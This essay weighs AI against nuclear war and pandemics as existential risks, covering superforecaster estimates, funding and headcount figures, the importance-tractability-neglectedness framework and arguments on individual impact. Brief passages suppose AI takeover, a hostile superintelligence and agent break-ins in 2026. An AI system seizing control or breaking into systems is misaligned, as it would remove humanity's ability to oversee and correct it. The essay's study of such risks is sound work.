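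Nuclear risk has more history behind it than AI risk. The Commission counts 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. If each close call had a 5% chance of leading to war, the world had about a 34% chance of getting through all 21 without one. AI has no comparable count because, in the Commission's words, "no malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude" has happened.

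For the same reason, the Commission had no solid statistical model for either of its extinction threats. TecnoAndroid reports that the Commission relied on structured consultations with experts and the judgement of superforecasters, and CNN adds that the forecasters disagreed widely about AI. If some of them took part in the 2022 tournament or had read its results, the Commission's judgement on AI adds little to the earlier evidence. Even if all the participants were new, the judgement would come from the same method, asking well-informed people what they believe. The Commission's modelling of obesity and blood pressure uses health data from 204 countries and territories, but that can't make the AI figure more reliable. The Commission's stated aim was to prompt action on all 17 threats, and it did not set out to rank them.

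### Which threat people put first

People who rank AI first usually have extinction or existential catastrophe in mind, and many of them expect advanced AI soon. Both groups in the tournament also ranked AI first for extinction by 2100. Ord's table does the same for existential catastrophe, with a risk from AI a hundred times that from nuclear war. When Ord revisited his largest risks in 2024, he thought the outlook had improved for climate change and worsened for nuclear war, while developments in AI pointed both ways. These changes are too small to alter his ranking, because the gaps between the risks are so wide.

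The gaps would be narrower if a collapsed civilisation might never rebuild. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. If one in ten of those catastrophes led to permanent collapse, the existential risk from nuclear war would be 0.4%, slightly more than their 0.38% for extinction from AI. But the AI figure leaves out takeovers with survivors, which would also add to the existential risk.

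Other people put nuclear war or pandemics first. Yann LeCun considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni has also put other dangers ahead of AI. Nuclear weapons exist in large numbers and pandemics have killed hundreds of millions of people, while an AI takeover would require abilities that no system has yet shown. The superforecasters of 2022 also ranked nuclear war first as a cause of catastrophe. The view is strongest for the next few years, when nuclear weapons will certainly exist but superintelligence may not.

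Ranking AI below older threats over a longer period needs a further argument. A threat's long history shows that it is real, but not that a newer threat is smaller. Nuclear war, for example, had no history in 1935. LeCun's confidence depends on his belief that present methods won't lead to human-level AI. If he is wrong about that, the record of older threats is no reason to rank AI below them.

Forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, put AI either level with nuclear war or far ahead of it, depending on the question and the date. Hadshar quotes an older set that gives a 3.99% chance of an AI failure killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost exactly the chance superforecasters gave nuclear war. In the essay on loss of control, two other Metaculus forecasts multiplied together give 17% for nearly the same event.

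RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government was more cautious. It examined AI together with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and declined to judge with confidence whether the danger from AI was rising or falling. That position was defensible before the agent break-ins of 2026, but it is now harder to defend as a view of what AI systems can do and are inclined to do. Governments and companies have also become more alert, however, and the overall danger RAND was assessing depends on both.

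### Whether the estimates can support a ranking

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past cases to count and no theory precise enough to derive the probabilities from. A forecaster's good record on elections or oil prices doesn't show that they can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.01% risk.

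The usual scoring methods make this worse. Forecasters often receive a Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If the true chance is p and a forecaster says q, the expected penalty for the error is

(q − p)²

A person who says 60% for a coin toss gets a penalty of 0.01. A person who gives 1% to a danger whose real chance is 0.1% gets a penalty of 0.000081, about 120 times smaller, despite exaggerating the danger tenfold. Forecasters can therefore rank at the top while being badly wrong about rare events. Their errors also take a long time to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of a series of independent disasters, about 300 of them have to fail to happen before there is strong evidence that 1% was too high.

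Much of this applies to nuclear war too. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that even the one wartime use of nuclear weapons, in 1945, is a poor guide for forecasters. Japan didn't know the weapons existed, so the United States could not have coerced it by threatening to use them. Forecasters would need many more uses and near misses to find out whether their probabilities are accurate. Doubts about reliability weaken both estimates, so they can't justify ranking nuclear war above AI.

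But leaders act on such estimates even when nobody can check them. The Carnegie Endowment, citing the journalist Bob Woodward, recounts that in late 2022 American intelligence agencies put a 50% chance on Russia using tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops in Kherson. The estimate apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that even a rise from 5% to 15% was extremely serious, and that such fears partly explained American reluctance to send Ukraine long-range weapons. Leaving out the number would only have made the officials' assumptions harder for others to see and challenge.

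This answers the claim that people should stop estimating, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate. Kherson was an easier case than AI, because the agencies were judging one leader's likely choice within weeks and had spies and satellites. Nobody has evidence of that kind about the goals of AI systems that don't exist yet.

A ranking of risks can be right even if the individual estimates are badly wrong, as long as the gaps between them are wide enough. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 is almost 90 times their figure for asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes. Either estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the order. Their extinction estimate for AI is only five times the one for nuclear war, and an error of that size is quite possible. For catastrophe, the estimates for AI and nuclear war differ by less than a factor of two, which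 is too small a gap to mean much, particularly as the forecasts date from 2022.

The superforecasters and experts differed eightfold in their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, yet Hindustan Times notes that both groups considered AI and nuclear war much bigger worries than anything else. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that AI accounts for 67% of the danger than against the claim that it belongs near the top. Whether AI or nuclear war ranks first depends on the outcome, the period and the expected speed of AI progress. The case for ranking agentic AI first is strongest for extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100, and weakest for mass death by 2030.

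The tournament's participants also treated the size of a risk and the best use of money as separate questions. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. When superforecasters were asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, their final answers put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI deserved less money than nuclear war overall but was receiving too small a share of current spending.

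## From the size of a risk to its priority

Superforecasters could put nuclear war first when dividing a whole budget and AI first for extra money without contradicting themselves, because how much money a problem deserves in total is a separate question from how much good additional money would do. Someone choosing where to work or give needs to know the marginal effect, which is how much risk one more person or dollar would remove. That effect may be small even for the largest risk if thousands of people already work on it, or if nobody knows how to reduce it.

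### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody can observe a marginal effect on extinction risk, so people break it into parts that are easier to estimate. Holden Karnofsky developed the approach around 2013 at what later became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford, put it into mathematical form in late 2014, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses his version. For existential risk it reads

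risk removed / extra person = (risk removed / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort / extra person)

The share of the problem solved appears once below a line and once above, and so does the percentage increase in effort. Both cancel, which leaves the risk removed per extra person. The three factors are:

- **Importance**: how much risk would disappear if people solved the whole problem.
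- **Tractability**: what share of the problem a given increase in effort, usually a doubling, would solve.
- **Neglectedness**: how large an increase one more person represents. Joining ten people adds 10% to the effort, and joining a thousand adds 0.1%.

People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later effort usually achieves less. If every doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem, the returns are logarithmic. Take a risk of size I with n people working on it, where a doubling solves a share T. One more person then removes

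I × T × log₂(1 + 1/n)

which is close to 1.44 × I × T / n once there are a few dozen people. If two risks are equally tractable, the comparison comes down to the size of each risk divided by the number of people working on it.

Here is an invented example, in which doubling the effort would remove a tenth of either risk.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe | 3% | 0.3% |
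| People working on it | 1,000 | 50 |
| Removed by doubling the effort | 0.3 points | 0.03 points |
| Removed by one more person | 0.00043 points | 0.00086 points |

One more person does about twice as much good working on B as on A, although A is ten times larger. This is true only until B has 100 people. After that, newcomers should divide in proportion to the size of the risks, with ten joining A for each one who joins B.

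B's lead also disappears if B is half as tractable, so that doubling the effort on it removes only 5% of the risk. If doubling the effort removes only 1%, one more person does five times as much good on A as on B.

80,000 Hours would consider B's twofold lead a close call. On its scale for scoring problems, two points mean a factor of ten, so a twofold lead is worth 0.6 points. The organization is reasonably confident in a comparison only when the totals differ by at least four points, or a hundredfold.

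### How much money and how many people

The best headcount is for AI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 people in policy, governance research and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimates come from team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published work and a lot of guesswork. They include safety teams at AI companies, such as 40 technical staff at Anthropic, but leave out people who work on safety only some of the time. One commenter noticed that each revision raises the counts for past years, and suggested that the technical figure might be 50% to 100% too low. *Safety Research & Resources*, an unsigned wiki page, cites an estimate of several thousand people when companies and universities are fully included.

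Funding has grown faster. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts total spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. In 2025 one adviser to donors, Longview Philanthropy, directed more than $60 million, and the funder Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in a year, although *AI safety funder bulletin* doesn't establish that all of this money goes to AI. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns of a coming "funding shock", based on an estimate that new philanthropy of all kinds could reach $37 billion to $100 billion a year. If 1% of the lower figure went to AI safety, that would be $370 million a year.

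Private funding for nuclear security has been shrinking. The MacArthur Foundation, once the biggest funder, has left the field, which now receives roughly $30 million to $40 million a year in private grants. The largest remaining philanthropic funder, Carnegie Corporation, has given a little over $160 million in four decades. In 2025 it joined other donors in a fund of $10.2 million over two years (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). These figures exclude government spending on reducing nuclear risk, which is probably in the billions.

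Any total for biosecurity funding depends on how much ordinary public health it includes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that one funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave $34 million in 2025, with 86% going to AI and 7%, or about $2.4 million, to biosecurity. Climate change gets far more money. *Safety Research & Resources* puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, excluding government and business investment. That figure needs a better source, but the ranking of causes by funding would stay the same even if it were wrong by a factor of five.

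Suppose private donors now spend $200 million a year on AI safety and $35 million on nuclear security, or 5.7 times as much on AI. The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100. If the two risks are equally tractable, those estimates imply that the next dollar would do about as much good in either field. On Ord's figures, AI is 100 times as great a risk as nuclear war, so the next dollar would do about 17 times as much good if spent on AI safety.

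Counting government spending on nuclear security would raise AI's priority relative to nuclear war, and counting AI companies' spending on safety would lower it. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the effort aimed directly at a problem, and lowers its estimate of the problem's tractability if others are already solving much of it by accident. Whichever effort is counted, the estimates of risk and effort must cover the same problem. Many of the 1,100 people in AI safety work on misuse, so dividing the risk from agentic AI alone by all 1,100 makes work on agentic AI look more crowded than it is.

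### When the framework misleads

Logarithmic returns are a default assumption for problems people know little about. Cotton-Barratt argues that they fit fields containing many separate problems of very different difficulty. One of his examples is American drug approvals, where the number of approved drugs has risen in a roughly straight line while research spending has grown exponentially, as it would under logarithmic returns. But he expects higher returns at the start of a field, and cites a study in which returns in new fields followed a square-root curve instead.

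This makes more difference than it seems. The table returns to risks A and B and assumes that both follow the same curve.

| How the share solved grows with the number of people | Where one more person does more good |
|---|---|
| With the logarithm | B, by a factor of 2 |
| With the square root | A, by a factor of 2.2 |
| In direct proportion | A, by a factor of 10 |

The square root might describe AI safety better because the field is young, in which case its growing headcount would be a weaker reason to work elsewhere. EA Forum's *Diminishing returns* mentions that the researcher Michael Dickens finds no detectable decline in returns to work on existential risk, though it is hard to see how anyone could measure those returns well enough to detect one.

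Returns can also rise. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming 'declining returns' in small charities* points out that in a small organisation the fifth employee may achieve more than the fourth. Some problems need a minimum effort before anything happens. A second million dollars would have done almost nothing to vaccinate the world against Covid-19, but increasing spending from $100 billion to $200 billion might have done a great deal. In such cases the most neglected problem may be the worst one for a person to work on alone. A problem may also be neglected because nobody can find a way to work on it, or because there is no organisation to fund.

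Tractability is the hardest factor to estimate, since it requires a guess about what future work will achieve. Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* that most problems should be within a factor of 100 of one another in tractability. He starts from a problem where each doubling of effort has a 10% chance of success. If a problem were ten times less tractable, a 10% chance would take about a thousand times the effort, and most solvable problems are easier than that. If it were ten times more tractable, one doubling would solve it, and such problems are rare. The argument assumes logarithmic returns, and Kwa excludes problems with no solution and problems, such as teleportation, that nobody knows how to start on.

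Risks A and B differ by a factor of ten in size and twenty in crowding. A hundredfold range in tractability is still wide enough that it could easily outweigh either difference. An estimate of how many people work on a risk is useful, but the risk's priority may depend mostly on a guess about tractability.

Efforts to reduce a risk can also increase it. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, reports that leading researchers on existential risk oppose research into deflecting asteroids, because the same technology could send an asteroid towards the earth. A commenter on Kwa's essay cites a similar remark by Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, that almost every intervention he examines in that area is as likely to do harm as good. If a project has a 60% chance of removing some amount of risk and a 40% chance of adding the same amount, its expected benefit is a fifth of what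 its supporters hope for. At 50% the benefit is zero, however large and neglected the problem. The scoring system can't represent projects with zero or negative expected benefit, because even its lowest score stands for a small benefit.

### Whether AI alignment is a single problem

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah once used all three factors to argue for working on AI risk. Leaving aside a person's own skills, he thought AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, was the most valuable direct work on existential risk. He considered the risk at least comparable to the others and extremely neglected. He also called alignment a "single problem", with a fairly specific technical description and perhaps a single solution to all of it.

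Nuclear war could start through a false alarm, a border conflict or a leader's miscalculation, and a better early-warning system does little about border conflicts or miscalculation. By contrast, developers could use a training method that reliably gave AI systems the intended goals for every new system. Shah acknowledged that there are also reasons to think alignment is less tractable than other problems.

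Commenters on Kwa's essay give some of those reasons. They say that alignment may not be one problem, and that nobody has stated it precisely enough to recognise a solution. One guesses that researchers had already put in at least 100,000 hours without agreeing on an approach. Another quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, as seeing no promising way to approach the core of the problem. If that is right, alignment belongs with teleportation among Kwa's exceptions. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the institute's technical work as ending in 2024, when it turned to advocacy.

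Every developer would also have to adopt a technical solution, including any that found it expensive. Carlsmith's worry about reckless companies overtaking cautious ones applies here, and Shah's argument doesn't resolve it. Persuading every company and government to use a known method is a political problem, and political problems seldom have a single solution.

If a problem has only one solution, half of that solution might remove hardly any of the risk. To account for this, the framework treats a 10% chance of solving the whole problem as equal to a guaranteed 10% reduction in the risk. That is a fair way to compare careers, provided people accept that most of them will achieve little.

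The claim about neglect is also dated. By the 2025 count, the field has nearly tripled since 2022. However, a commenter on that count thinks the number of people making AI more capable is growing by 30% to 40% a year, against 21% for technical safety, so safety work may be falling further behind capabilities work even as it gets more crowded. Shah's argument still gives technical researchers a good reason to look at alignment first, but it doesn't show that alignment is more tractable than pandemic defence, where people can already name specific things to buy, such as respirators and sewage monitoring.

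### How much the future counts

Importance has so far meant a probability, but a 1% chance of extinction is worse than a 1% chance of mass death. How much worse depends on whether future people count. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Today the first would kill about 8.2 billion people and the second about 83 million more. If only people alive now count, the second war is roughly 1% worse. Parfit thought it was many times worse because it would also prevent all future lives.

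This choice can reverse the ranking of AI and nuclear war. Suppose that catastrophes short of extinction kill a fifth of humanity on average. The superforecasters' figures for 2100 then imply an expected toll, at today's population, of about 71 million deaths from nuclear war and 61 million from AI. AI ranks higher if extinction is counted as more than 1.4 times the deaths it causes. If the smaller catastrophes kill half of humanity on average, that multiplier has to exceed 3.6 for AI to rank higher.

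It might seem that anyone who cares about future generations should count extinction millions of times over. Thorstad's paper argues that this doesn't follow for people who think the risk is high. In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, compared with almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

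Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, counting the current century. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth no more than halving a 2% risk, and removing all of this century's risk is worth just one extra century. Pessimism weakens the case for prevention more when reductions are measured in percentage points. Taking one point off a 2% risk is worth half a century, but taking one point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century.

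If later centuries are more valuable than this one, reducing existential risk is worth more at any level of risk, but the increase is greatest when the risk is low. If a century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries like this one when the risk is 20% per century, and nearly 50,000 when it is 0.2%.

Within this model, the argument doesn't change how AI and an engineered pandemic rank as existential risks, because both would destroy the same future, but it does narrow the gap between existential risks and everything else. At a risk of 20% per century, extinction would mean losing about five centuries of expected future. If the deaths of everyone alive are equivalent to a loss of about one century, extinction is roughly five times as bad as those deaths alone. That is still enough to put AI ahead of nuclear war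 on the superforecasters' figures, but far from enough to make every other cause trivial.

Thorstad also accepts that some work may be worth doing for the sake of people alive today. In the invented example, one more person working on risk A would save about 36,000 of them in expectation, but this figure depends on the generous assumption that doubling the effort removes a tenth of the risk.

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay high. On the "time of perils" view, which goes back to Carl Sagan, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and will be fairly safe if it survives the next few centuries. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth on this view, measured in centuries of human life, if the risk is 20% per century while the danger lasts.

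| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. A person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend should do a lot to survive it, but if the same daily chance lasted a whole year, they would do better to enjoy the time they have. The 0.01% in the bottom row is especially hard to reach. It is about the highest natural risk consistent with humanity's long survival, so people would have to remove nearly all the danger they have created and keep it from returning.

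Thorstad thinks the reasons for expecting such a large fall in risk are weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how that would cut the risk a hundredfold or more. In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. But the model assumes that danger comes from consumption, while the largest risks on Ord's list come from new technology. It also assumes that societies spend their money well. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence.

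He leaves aside the argument that matters most for AI, that safe superintelligence could end the dangerous period by managing the other threats. If it could, AI would deserve more effort than its share of this century's risk suggests. But whoever controlled such a system might also be able to impose a permanent dictatorship. Nobody yet knows whether the risk after superintelligence would be 1% a century or 0.01%. If the danger lasts two centuries, that difference alone changes the value of preventing extinction today by a factor of 100.

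## Whether one person's effort makes a difference

The formula in the last section gave every extra person a small slice of risk to remove. One more person joining the thousand already working on risk A, for example, lowered it by 0.00043 percentage points. But a catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, and it is hard to believe that one researcher, donor or campaigner more or less will settle which. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem, and usually discuss it with everyday examples such as voting and buying meat. Applied to global risks, the argument goes like this:

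- Whether a catastrophe happens depends on what a very large number of people do.
- No single person's contribution will change whether it happens.
- A contribution that changes nothing does no good.
- Nobody has a reason to give up time or money for something that does no good.

If all four claims are true, individuals should ignore global risks. The claim about large numbers is mostly true, though some jobs give people far more influence than others. Philosophers have argued against the other three, especially the claim that no single contribution will change anything.

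### A small chance of a large effect

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, thinks the argument mistakes a small chance for no chance. He cites an estimate that one vote in a large, closely fought state has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. The country had about 200 million people by his count. If the better candidate would bring each of them an average benefit worth $10, the expected benefit of one vote is

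$10 × 200 million / 100 million = $20

The vote will almost certainly change nothing, but it is still worth casting if the voter values the time and trouble at less than $20.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A shopper has no idea how many other people will buy a chicken that day, so there is a 1 in 25 chance that the day's total, including the shopper's own, is an exact multiple of 25. If it is, the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer without that purchase. The expected effect of a purchase is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered each chicken separately. With bigger crates, the chance falls and the effect grows in proportion, so the expected effect is still one chicken.

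Kagan shows that either all of the butcher's customers make a difference to his order or none do, so it isn't quite right to picture a single customer setting it off. If the butcher sells exactly 150 chickens, all 150 customers can truthfully say that he would have ordered less without them, but if he sells 67, none of the customers can say so.

The same calculation applies to reducing a risk. Suppose 1,000 people could together lower a risk by one percentage point, but only by finishing safeguards that each need a full team. In the table, a newcomer has no information about how close the nearest team is to being full.

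| People needed per safeguard | Risk each safeguard removes | Chance that one person completes a team | Expected effect of one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 points | certain | 0.001 points |
| 50 | 0.05 points | 1 in 50 | 0.001 points |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 points |

In the bottom row, a person who predicts that their effort will make no difference will be right 999 times out of 1,000, but their expected effect is still a full share of the total.

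### Slack between the effort and the result

Kagan's calculation depends on the shopper not knowing how many other chickens the butcher will sell. He accepts that a shopper who somehow knew the number would be exactly 66 could buy the 67th without affecting any of the butcher's orders.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people can often be almost certain that their own choice won't tip a threshold. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. Richard will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that sales won't land on that threshold.

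In this example, the expected effect can be far below the average. If sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that by the 5,000 extra shirts gives an expected effect of about one sixteen-millionth of a shirt. The result depends heavily on the curve. If there is also a 1% chance each month that sales land anywhere between zero and 30,000, the expected effect is about 0.002 shirts, which is about 27,000 times higher but still far below one.

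Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain plenty of slack like Richard's unsold shirts. Unsold meat becomes dog food, for instance, so a small fall in demand can disappear before it reaches a farm.

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden replies that slack moves the thresholds further apart but doesn't remove them. Richard's customer knows where the threshold is and how many shirts usually sell, but a shopper who knows only that there is slack somewhere knows very little about either. Effects that seem to vanish may also appear later, since lower profits this year can discourage ranchers from investing next year. The expected effect also doesn't have to equal the average effect for the purchase to be wrong. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred, an expected effect of a hundredth of a chicken is about enough to condemn the purchase.

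Another reply, from the blog post *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), is that the best arguments against individual effort count equally against collective effort. If even a large group is unlikely to overcome the slack and change the outcome, the group is wasting its time too, and there is no puzzle about why each member should not take part.

Budolfson seems right that no formula guarantees each person an average share, but how much this matters depends on what people know. An arms treaty needs 67 votes in the US Senate. If only 30 senators support it, winning over one more achieves much less than a sixty-seventh of a treaty, but if 66 support it, one more secures its approval. Researchers working on AI or pandemics can't tell how close they are to a threshold in this way, so they are closer to Kagan's shopper than to Richard's customer. People who can find out how far away the threshold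 is should do so before relying on the average.

### Helping without being decisive

In some cases there may be no threshold. Parfit describes a crowd of thirsty men in the desert and an equal number of people who each have a pint of water to give. They pour the water into a cart, and it is divided equally among the men. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) uses a version with ten thousand people on each side, so each pint adds one drop to each man's share. No man could notice the drop, but all the pints together would end the men's thirst.

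Parfit thinks that pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice, so each pint does a little good. Kagan thinks the case as described is impossible. If no drop changed how a man felt, he would feel the same after ten thousand drops as after none, so at least one drop must cross a threshold and make a noticeable difference.

Nefsky accepts neither solution. In her view, a person can help bring about a result without making the difference to whether it happens. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out Nefsky's two conditions for helping. When the person acts, it must still be possible that the result won't happen, partly because too few people contributed, and also possible that it will happen, partly because enough did. People who bail out a sinking ship with buckets don't help in this sense if infallible pumps are about to start. If there are no pumps and the outcome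 is open, each bucket helps, even if the ship would have floated with one bucket fewer.

This argument is against the claim that a contribution that changes nothing does no good. Other philosophers reject the final claim, and say that people should do their part out of fairness or solidarity whether or not it achieves anything. Nefsky replies that someone who only wanted to express solidarity could hold up a supportive banner instead of giving water.

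Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails by its own standards, because it can't show in all the relevant cases that the reason to help is strong enough to outweigh a minor inconvenience. This is a serious weakness when comparing risks. Nobody knows how AI, nuclear war or pandemics will turn out, so work on any of them meets the two conditions, and the account provides a reason to work on each but no way to tell which reason is stronger. The puzzle about drops is also less pressing here, because humanity either survives or doesn't, whereas thirst comes in degrees. A contribution matters for extinction only through its effect on the chance that humanity survives.

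### What would have happened anyway

A person whose work succeeds may still have made little difference, because someone else might have done the same work. Parfit illustrates this with a flooding mine, where a hundred miners will drown unless four people stand on a platform so that their weight raises a lift. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people on your own elsewhere.

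If each rescuer takes an equal share of the credit, joining the other three is worth 25 lives, which beats ten. But the miners survive either way, so by joining you let ten people die. Now suppose that there is no fifth person, and that you could save fifty people elsewhere. A 25-life share now looks worse than fifty, but if you leave, the hundred miners drown. Parfit's rule handles both cases:

difference you make = what happens if you act − what happens if you don't

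The second term includes whatever the others would do in response. By this rule, you save nobody by joining the first rescue but a hundred people by joining the second. Each of your three companions in the second rescue also saves a hundred.

Parfit stipulates that the fifth rescuer will come, but in real life one can only guess. If the chance that the fifth rescuer comes is q, leaving to rescue ten other people saves 10 + 100q lives on average and staying saves 100, so leaving is better only if q is above 90%. A person who turns down important work because "someone else will do it" needs to be very confident of that, particularly if the other person is reasoning the same way.

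The effect of taking a job also depends on what the person you displace does next. Suppose you would achieve 100 units of risk reduction in a post at a safety organisation, and the runner-up would have achieved 90. If the runner-up leaves the field, you have added 10 units. If they achieve 80 in another safety post that would have stayed empty, you have added 90. Replaceability therefore reduces a person's effect most where there are many good applicants and few good posts.

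(Parfit also warns against using the rule to excuse people. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither made a difference, but they killed him together and both acted wrongly.)

### Arkhipov, Petrov and Zhdanov

Arguments that one person can change the world's fate often cite three men. The evidence about each is weaker than the legend, but all three cases are hard to dismiss.

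On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov helped to talk him out of it. Much of the popular story comes from Orlov, and other Soviet submariners have doubted it. Arkhipov later said the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it. Historians disagree about whether the rules required Arkhipov's consent to fire the torpedo, and nobody knows whether firing it would have led to a full-scale war. Arkhipov's influence came largely from his post as chief of staff of the submarine brigade, which let him argue with the captain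 as an equal. A junior officer could hardly have done so.

Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when satellites reported five American missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He was right, and the satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. But Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his critics point out that Soviet commanders would have wanted confirmation from ground radar before they retaliated. His defenders answer that relations between the superpowers were terrible that autumn and the leadership was primed to expect an attack.

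That dispute is easier to state in terms of replaceability. Suppose four in five of the officers who might have been on duty in Petrov's place would also have called it a false alarm, and a report of an attack would have led to war one time in ten. Petrov's presence then lowered the chance of war by 20% × 10%, or two percentage points. If the commanders would certainly have waited for the radar, his presence made no difference to that chance. Petrov suspected that his colleagues, who had a more purely military training, would have reported an attack.

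In 1958 **Viktor Zhdanov**, a deputy health minister of the Soviet Union, proposed to the World Health Assembly that the world eradicate smallpox. The Assembly agreed the following year, the last natural case occurred in 1977, and eradication has since saved tens of millions of lives. It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to Zhdanov. The head of the World Health Organization had proposed a similar idea in 1953 without success, and a regional campaign had already begun in the Americas. After 1959 the programme made slow progress for years with little money, until the Assembly voted in 1966, by a margin of two votes, to fund it properly. The Soviet Union gave huge quantities of vaccine, the American doctor D. A. Henderson ran the intensified campaign, and many local health workers found the cases.

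Someone would probably have proposed eradicating smallpox eventually, so Zhdanov's contribution was to make it happen sooner. The disease was still killing around two million people a year in 1967. If he brought its end forward by one year, he may have saved about a million lives. That is a small fraction of the number he is usually credited with, but more than almost anyone else has saved. He needed a government's backing to do it. He also later chaired the council that helped direct secret Soviet research on biological weapons, so his overall effect on the danger from disease is debatable.

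These cases show that individuals can matter enormously, but they are a poor guide to how often. People remember Petrov because the alarm reached him and he judged it correctly. They have forgotten the officers who were just as level-headed on nights when nothing happened, and the officials whose health proposals went nowhere. If 10,000 officers held comparable posts during the Cold War and two of them faced such a decision, a recruit had a 1 in 5,000 chance of facing one and couldn't have done much to improve those odds. The sample is also biased towards good outcomes, like humanity's record of survival, because few people might have survived to record the opposite choice in 1962 or 1983.

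### Tiny chances of enormous effects

Parfit and Kagan reply by multiplying the chance that one person's effort makes a difference by the benefit if it does. This argument works however small the chance is, and some people object that it would also justify conclusions that seem wrong.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment "Pascal's mugging" illustrates the problem with acting on tiny chances of huge benefits. In one version, a stranger asks you for five dollars and promises to use magical powers to save a trillion lives. If you think there is a 1 in 100 billion chance that this is true, the expected benefit is ten lives, and five dollars is a bargain. If you lower your estimate, the stranger can just promise more lives. Someone who always follows expected value can therefore end up handing over the money. Many people conclude that we should ignore chances below some limit. The eighteenth-century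 naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because that is roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, and such men don't worry about it.

But small chances add up. Parfit asks what would happen if nuclear engineers ignored every risk of one in a million. If each component of a reactor had that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there were 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days. He concludes that we shouldn't ignore a tiny chance when the stakes are very high or when people will run the risk very many times.

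There is another argument for maximizing expected value even when the chance of success is tiny. Most people would give up one percent of their chance of success to save ten times as many lives if they succeeded. Each such trade looks like an improvement, but someone who starts out certain to succeed has a 1 in 23,000 chance after a thousand trades and about a 1 in 540 million chance after two thousand. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which trade was the first bad one, and no answer looks natural. But accepting the gamble makes it hard to refuse the mugger. Philosophers haven't found a solution that most of them accept.

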